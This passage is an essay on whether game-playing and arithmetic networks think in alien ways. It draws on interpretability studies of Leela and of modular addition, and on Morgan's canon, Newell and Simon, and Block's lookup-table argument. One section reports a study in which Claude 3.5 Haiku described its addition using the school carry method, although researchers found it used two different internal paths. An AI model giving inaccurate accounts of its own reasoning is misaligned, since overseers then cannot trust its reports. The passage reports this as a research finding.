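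Looking ahead is one of the most familiar processes in chess, and a network might learn it for an ordinary reason. Leela's training data came from an earlier program's tree search, and a network can predict the results of a search better if it can do some of the searching itself.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the chess network does not always play the correct move, even when it has computed it. They read off the move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, the top choice changed from queen moves to greedy captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move and finally to the correct knight sacrifice. In thousands of other puzzles, the correct move appeared in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with another.

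Sandmann and colleagues examined 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The network's look-ahead worked normally in them, and in 97 per cent its estimate of the result was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move. Later layers gave more weight to safety. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safety, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

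A spectator of these games would see a cautious, rather ordinary move and no sign of the sacrifice that the network had found and dropped. If the last layers had favored cautious moves a little less, the same calculation would have produced a move that people might call alien.

### Adding numbers with waves

In Leela, a familiar process can lead to a surprising move, but a network can also use an unfamiliar process to get an ordinary result. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime. The prime was 113, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

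A person adds 70 and 60 and takes away 113. Nanda and colleagues found that the networks turn addition into rotation. A simplified version of the method goes like this:

1. Place the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly round a circle, so that each step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2 degrees.
2. Add the rotations. The total is 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn and 54.2 degrees more.
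3. Compare the result with the position of every possible answer. The number 17 is at 54.2 degrees, so it fits exactly.

The network does not store the angles as such. It stores each number's horizontal and vertical position on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of the angle, and both trace a wave as the number increases. To combine two rotations, it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

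For 70 and 60, the right-hand side is (−0.731)(−0.981) − (−0.682)(−0.193), which is about 0.586, the cosine of 54.2 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine.

One circle is not enough in practice, because 18 is only about three degrees from 17 and fits almost as well. The network therefore repeats the calculation on circles where the numbers go round several times. The table shows how well four possible answers fit on three circles. The fit is the cosine of the angle between the possible answer and the result, so a perfect fit is 1. The numbers of turns are invented for the example.

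| Possible answer | 1 turn | 20 turns | 40 turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.443 | −0.608 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 0.986 | −0.981 | 0.925 | 0.930 |
| 34 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 2.578 |

On two of the circles, 34 is close to the right answer, but the slow circle separates them, so only 17 fits all three. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight waves. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the calculation and observing how the answers changed.

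Nobody designed this method for the network. The network first memorises the sums in its training data. The wave calculation develops gradually alongside the memorised answers, which later fade. Researchers have since found similar methods in other types of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small set of waves in networks that read their inputs one after another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how waves arise in an even simpler design and traces them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start well in a random network come to dominate during training.

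The network uses no concept that people lack, since mathematicians have used waves for two centuries. But the process is unfamiliar in the sense that hardly anyone would add two whole numbers by multiplying cosines. It can't be inferred from the output, because the network's answer, 17, is the same one a child would get using a clock face marked from 0 to 112.

### What a language model reports about its own adding

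A similar mismatch turned up in a much larger network. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two paths working side by side. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply gave the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This explains well how people do the sum, and the explanation presumably appeared many times in the model's training text, but it does not describe the two paths the researchers found.

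Here the answer and the explanation both look human, but the process behind them does not. This complicates any comparison between AlphaDev, which gives no reasons, and people, who often do. Even if a system gave a clear reason for leaving out the copy instruction, it might have found the shorter kernel in some other way.

Training can therefore produce unfamiliar processes without anyone intending it. But a reader who looked for them by searching for strange output would have missed both of these adding networks and picked out the chess tablebases, which contain no trained network.

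### How much an inspection can establish

These accounts of what networks do are interpretations, and researchers have disagreed about even small networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn a different way of adding. The method a network learns may therefore depend on details that have little to do with the task.

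Researchers have also studied networks trained on permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that a network represents each permutation as a grid of numbers and combines permutations by multiplying their grids, which would make the rotation method one case of a general rule. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined a network trained on permutations of five and six items and gave a different explanation, based on sorting the permutations into families. It found that the network could learn a variety of internal solutions. It also warned that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions, even in such a simple and well-understood setting.

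If people disagree about a network that only rearranges five items, we should be cautious about claims to have found a concept in AlphaZero. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) criticizes the ad hoc standards researchers use to judge such findings. The best evidence so far comes from interventions, where researchers change something inside the network and correctly predict the effect on its output.

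Inspections like these are also biased towards the familiar, because they are best at confirming that a network uses ideas people already have. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead because people know how to build chess programs that use it. McGrath and colleagues could probe only for concepts that someone had put into a formula.

AlphaDev would still be a promising case for the same tools. A probe could test whether its network computes Ullrich and Hack's count of the orderings left to sort. Altering the relevant activations could then test whether the network's choice of instructions depends on that count.

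## Whether search counts as a way of thinking

Suppose researchers examined AlphaDev's network and found that it keeps track of how many orderings are left to sort. Some people would say that AlphaDev had thought about the problem and others that it had only calculated, even if they agreed on everything that happens in the network. The disagreement matters because an unfamiliar process can't be an alien way of thinking unless it is a way of thinking.

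Some writers would not call it thinking when a simpler process can explain the result. Others regard search itself as a form of thinking. Still others say that whether a program thinks depends on how it processes information, regardless of how good its results are.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog first lifted the latch by accident and gradually learned to repeat the movement, after which it seemed to understand latches.

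In 1894 Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's canon. Under this rule, we may not attribute an action to "the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" (Thomas 2019, *Morgan's Canon*). In 1903 Morgan added that the lower process must explain the action "fairly". Morgan also wrote that simplicity is "no necessary criterion of truth", although textbooks often present the canon as a preference for simple explanations.

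Someone who applied the canon to AlphaTensor would argue that the program tries moves, scores them and adjusts its network to favour those that scored well. If these processes are enough to produce its schemes, there is no reason to credit it with mathematical insight as well.

Morgan's reasons may not apply to programs. *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) traces the canon to his beliefs that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If those beliefs are right, behaviour that a lower faculty already produces gives no reason to think a higher one evolved. But a network does not inherit simple faculties from its ancestors, and there is no agreed scale for ranking its processes. *Morgan's Canon* (Steward, 2018) argues that people have extended the canon to contexts where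 it does not belong.

The philosopher Marta Halina (2026), in *Morgan's Canon*, describes a narrower use of the canon that suits programs better. If researchers already know that a species can learn by association, as Morgan's dog did, they should rule out that explanation before they infer anything more sophisticated. We often know which simple processes a program has, too, but this use of the canon applies only to processes of the program in question. The success of random walks on 4 × 4 matrices doesn't show that AlphaTensor worked in a similar way.

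Halina also reports that many philosophers consider the canon an obstacle to research. One difficulty is that "simple" can mean several things. Explaining chimpanzee behaviour through learning by association alone involves the fewest mental processes. But because chimpanzees are closely related to us, an explanation that also gives them human-like causal learning may require fewer evolutionary changes.

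The canon can also bias researchers against abilities that exist. If a higher process and a lower one would produce the same behaviour, anyone who follows the canon will choose the lower one, even when the higher one is responsible. This could happen with the networks that add numbers using waves. Memory alone would explain their correct answers to the sums in their training data, so an observer who saw only those answers and followed the canon would miss the wave calculation. The observer would discover the mistake only by testing the networks on new sums.

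### The frame that people built

A more specific argument accepts that AlphaTensor found something new but gives people most of the credit. In an online forum, a commenter objected to the claim that AlphaTensor had rediscovered Strassen's algorithm. The commenter divided the algorithm into three parts:

- the idea of splitting matrices into blocks and using the same method again on the blocks
- the idea that some rearrangement of the products might save work at each stage, so it is worth looking for one
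- the rearrangement itself

AlphaTensor found only the rearrangement. People had supplied everything else, including the game, the allowed coefficients and the score. One commenter found a program improving a "combinatorial rejiggering" much less surprising than a program discovering a human algorithm. In a later discussion of AlphaEvolve, a participant asked whether any of its improvements came from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness", and said a system that came up with its own mathematical concepts would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence.

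One way to test how much of the discovery came from the framing of the problem is to change the framing. An unguided player would hardly ever finish AlphaTensor's game, but a random walk on a flip graph, where every scheme is already correct, reaches AlphaTensor's best-known result in about a minute. A better framing can therefore let a random search find what otherwise takes a trained network.

If Lipton's account of Strassen's discovery is right, framing the problem was the harder part for Strassen too. But further progress was still difficult after that. Mathematicians had known how to apply such schemes to blocks since 1969, yet it took 53 years for anyone to get below 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices in mod-2 arithmetic.

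The argument about the frame is a good answer to who deserves credit, but a weaker one to whether AlphaTensor thinks. Laderman also found his scheme for 3 × 3 matrices within a frame that Strassen had set up, and nobody concludes that Laderman wasn't thinking.

### Search as problem solving

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, would have rejected the contrast between searching and thinking. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), they proposed that people and computers both solve problems by heuristic search, producing possible solutions and changing them step by step until one passes a test. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing the more promising steps.

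Their simplest example is an equation such as 5x + 3 = 2x + 12. A program could try one number after another until both sides agree, and Newell and Simon would not call that intelligent. It could also compare the equation with the form of the answer, "x = a number", and remove whatever doesn't fit:

1. Subtract 2x from both sides, which leaves 3x + 3 = 12.
2. Subtract 3 from both sides, which leaves 3x = 9.
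3. Divide both sides by 3, which leaves x = 3.

This is still a search, they argued, but every step goes in the right direction. Intelligence therefore lies in using information about the problem to avoid searching, not in the amount of searching. If the solutions were scattered at random, intelligence would not help, because no method could do better than any other except by luck.

Newell and Simon used chess to compare human thinking with machine search. The programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than 100. Newell and Simon attributed much of the difference to knowledge, since a master can recognise about 50,000 patterns on the board and knows how to respond to them. They thought brute force had become a much less promising route to good chess, but IBM's Deep Blue relied heavily on it when it beat the world champion, Garry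 Kasparov, in 1997. That result counted against their forecast but not against their account of intelligence, which never equated strong play with selective search.

Newell and Simon had evidence that people use heuristic search as computers do, rather than simply assuming it. Many of the basic mechanisms in their General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, came from studying what people said when asked to think aloud while solving problems. Such reports may leave out most of what goes on in a person's head, but they suggest that at least some human thinking is search, and in those cases a program that searches is doing something people also do.

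### AlphaGo's imagined games

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, compares the search program AlphaGo with animals instead of people, asking whether it would pass psychologists' tests for animal insight.

In one of these tests, food hangs from a raven's perch on a string too long to pull up in one go. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then pulled up a length, held it down with a foot and reached for the next, repeating this without error until it had the food. If the raven had never practised, it may have worked out the whole sequence in its head.

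Halina identifies two abilities that researchers consider important for such insight. One is trying out actions mentally before performing them. The other is understanding things in general terms, such as knowing that a stiff object can support weight, whatever its usual purpose. In one experiment, people had to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Few thought of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, because they saw it only as a container.

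AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Before each move, it runs a tree search much like AlphaTensor's, but it also plays each line quickly through to the end of an imaginary game, which helps it judge who is likely to win. It can therefore reject a bad move without having lost a real game by it, and choose a good move that its network did not favour. Halina concludes that this search resembles how animals try out scenarios in their minds.

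AlphaGo, however, had an enormous amount of practice, which psychologists try to rule out as an explanation when they test animals. It learned from 160,000 human games and then from many millions against itself. Without any search, its move-choosing network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that plays at strong amateur level. Much of AlphaGo's skill must therefore come from past games and not from imagining new ones. But search adds something, because it can examine moves the network does not recommend.

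AlphaGo fails the second test. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners gets extra points. Human players can usually take such a rule into account, but AlphaGo would keep playing for the ordinary score. Its training and inputs are specific to one version of the game and one board size.

Betty, a crow at Oxford, shows why both tests matter. After another crow flew off with a hooked wire, Betty bent a straight one into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers thought she might understand hooks. But she sometimes bent the wire and then used the wrong end, and later studies found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild. Her behaviour may have been partly routine, so Morgan's canon would have been good advice in this case.

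### Is the thinking alien, or only larger in scale?

If AlphaGo's search is a kind of thinking, it might be an alien kind. Halina calls the way AlphaGo arrives at its moves "unlike that found in animals" and says it can change how people understand Go in ways that do not seem open to human minds.

Part of her explanation is that AlphaGo lacks some human habits. Go players learn a proverb warning that playing on the second line from the edge leads to defeat, but AlphaGo sometimes plays there repeatedly and wins. Proverbs help people learn, but they can also keep people from seeing a good move, much as knowing the box's usual purpose kept people from seeing it as a shelf. Beginners lack these habits too, though, and nobody would call their thinking alien. AlphaGo differs from a beginner mainly in having played many millions of games.

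AlphaTensor's search for each move is smaller than it sounds, because the huge numbers come from training. It tries 200 to 800 continuations per move, more than a grandmaster's 100 branches but far fewer than an early chess program's million, although the three figures do not count quite the same thing.

AlphaGo's narrowness makes it different in kind from a human player. A person who gets better at Go can still understand a changed rule, and AlphaGo can't. But this is a limitation, whereas the word "alien" usually suggests that AlphaGo has something people lack. If it does, that is most likely in what its networks learned from all those games, which we can't find out by examining the steps of the search.

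### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block imagined the machine mentioned earlier to challenge the idea that good behaviour is enough for intelligence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, there are only finitely many conversations that people could type, so in principle a large team could list them all and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly.

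The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could pass the test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the cleverness belongs to whoever wrote the conversations.

From this Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, though the process need not be like ours. If we met Martians who talked, traded and wrote books as we do, and then found that their minds worked very differently, he says it would be mere prejudice to refuse to call them intelligent. His argument therefore allows for alien thinking. It excludes only processes that are too simple, though he admits that he can't say exactly how rich a process has to be.

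Block uses a chess example to answer the objection that he is just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. A player faces two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Once we know this, we stop admiring the player's chess, and we don't feel that anyone has changed the meaning of a word. We already accept that a performance can mislead us about the ability behind it.

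### The size of the table

Another common reply is that the machine could not exist. Block considers an estimate that 10¹⁵ different sentences might be worth saying at each point. An hour's conversation might have 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

Block says it doesn't matter that the lookup table couldn't exist, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence meant the ability to reply sensibly, even an impossible machine with that ability would be intelligent. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes a reply by Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never offered a definition. They argue that he needed to claim only that a machine thinks if it passes the test in the real world, where no machine could pass by using such a table.

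Dowe and Hájek, whom McDermott also discusses, would further require the program to be of reasonable size. To reply sensibly without storing every conversation, a program has to compress what it knows about the world. A table of best moves for AlphaTensor's game would be far too large to meet this requirement. In mod-2 arithmetic, each of the 4,096 cells for 4 × 4 matrices is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible positions, or about 10¹²³³, and no computer could store a move for each. AlphaTensor's network must be using something that many positions have in common, though that could be anything from a deep idea to a large set of rough rules.

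McDermott raises a different objection. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind, and we are willing to say it thinks. A second program could then work out the first program's replies in every possible hour-long conversation and store them in a table, without a person writing any of them. McDermott sees the table as a faster version of the original program, and argues that if the original had thoughts, we can't just assume that the table has none.

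I doubt many readers will accept that looking up a stored reply is thinking, but the objection exposes a gap in Block's thought experiment. Most of the work went into making the table, and Block considers only how the machine uses it. Chess tablebases raise the same difficulty, since nearly all the work goes into building them.

### Four cases

The table applies the three approaches to four kinds of program. The writers discussed above did not consider all of these cases, so some of the answers are inferences from their arguments.

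| Does it think? | Following Morgan's canon | If search is thinking | Judging by inner process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | Not while it is looking up moves | No |
| Random walk | No | Barely | Probably not |
| Tree search with a learned guide | Only if planning moves is a higher process | Yes, in a narrow area | Possibly |
| Network without search | Not without evidence from inside it | Possibly | Depends on what it computes |

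The lookup table is an awkward case for Newell and Simon, who equated intelligence with using information to reach a solution as directly as possible, because nothing is more direct than looking up the answer. They could reply that they were discussing systems with limited resources, which have to choose what to examine. That reply works for Block's impossible machine, but less well for a chess tablebase, which exists.

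A random walk on a flip graph is a search in Newell and Simon's sense, but its flips are random. Most of the information that makes it successful is in the graph, which mathematicians designed. On Newell and Simon's account, much of the intelligence in the result is therefore human.

AlphaGo and AlphaTensor try out moves before choosing one. We know this because their developers wrote the search, so we don't need Morgan's canon, which is a rule for inferring hidden processes from behaviour. Whether trying out moves in this way counts as planning or thought is still an open question. Block's argument doesn't settle it, because a search with a trained network is much richer than a lookup table but may still not be rich enough.

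New facts could make the most difference for a network that chooses its move without searching. Someone who followed the canon would at first credit it only with recognising patterns. Newell and Simon might still call it intelligent, since they thought that recognition could replace search. But Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network, which is the kind of evidence the canon requires. It also suggests that the network has some of the ability that Halina found in AlphaGo's search.

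### Facts and words

Much of the disagreement about tree search is therefore about what the word "thinking" means. Newell and Simon could describe AlphaTensor's steps in the same way as someone who denies that it thinks, and no further experiment on AlphaTensor would resolve their disagreement.

Block's work suggests how some of this disagreement could become a question of fact. He borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's idea that some words refer to whatever kind of thing our usual examples turn out to be. When biologists found that whales are mammals, though they look like fish, they were not just changing the meaning of "fish". If "thinking" works like this, we would need to know what people do when they think, and whether tree search is the same kind of process. That is a question for psychologists as much as for computer scientists. It may not have a single answer, since people might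 think in several different ways, and Block's example of the Martians suggests that thinkers need not all use the same kind of process.

Other differences can be tested without using the word "thinking." If Halina is right about general understanding, AlphaGo will play badly under a new rule. A similar test for AlphaTensor would be to give the trained network a table for an operation other than matrix multiplication and see how well it does without further training.
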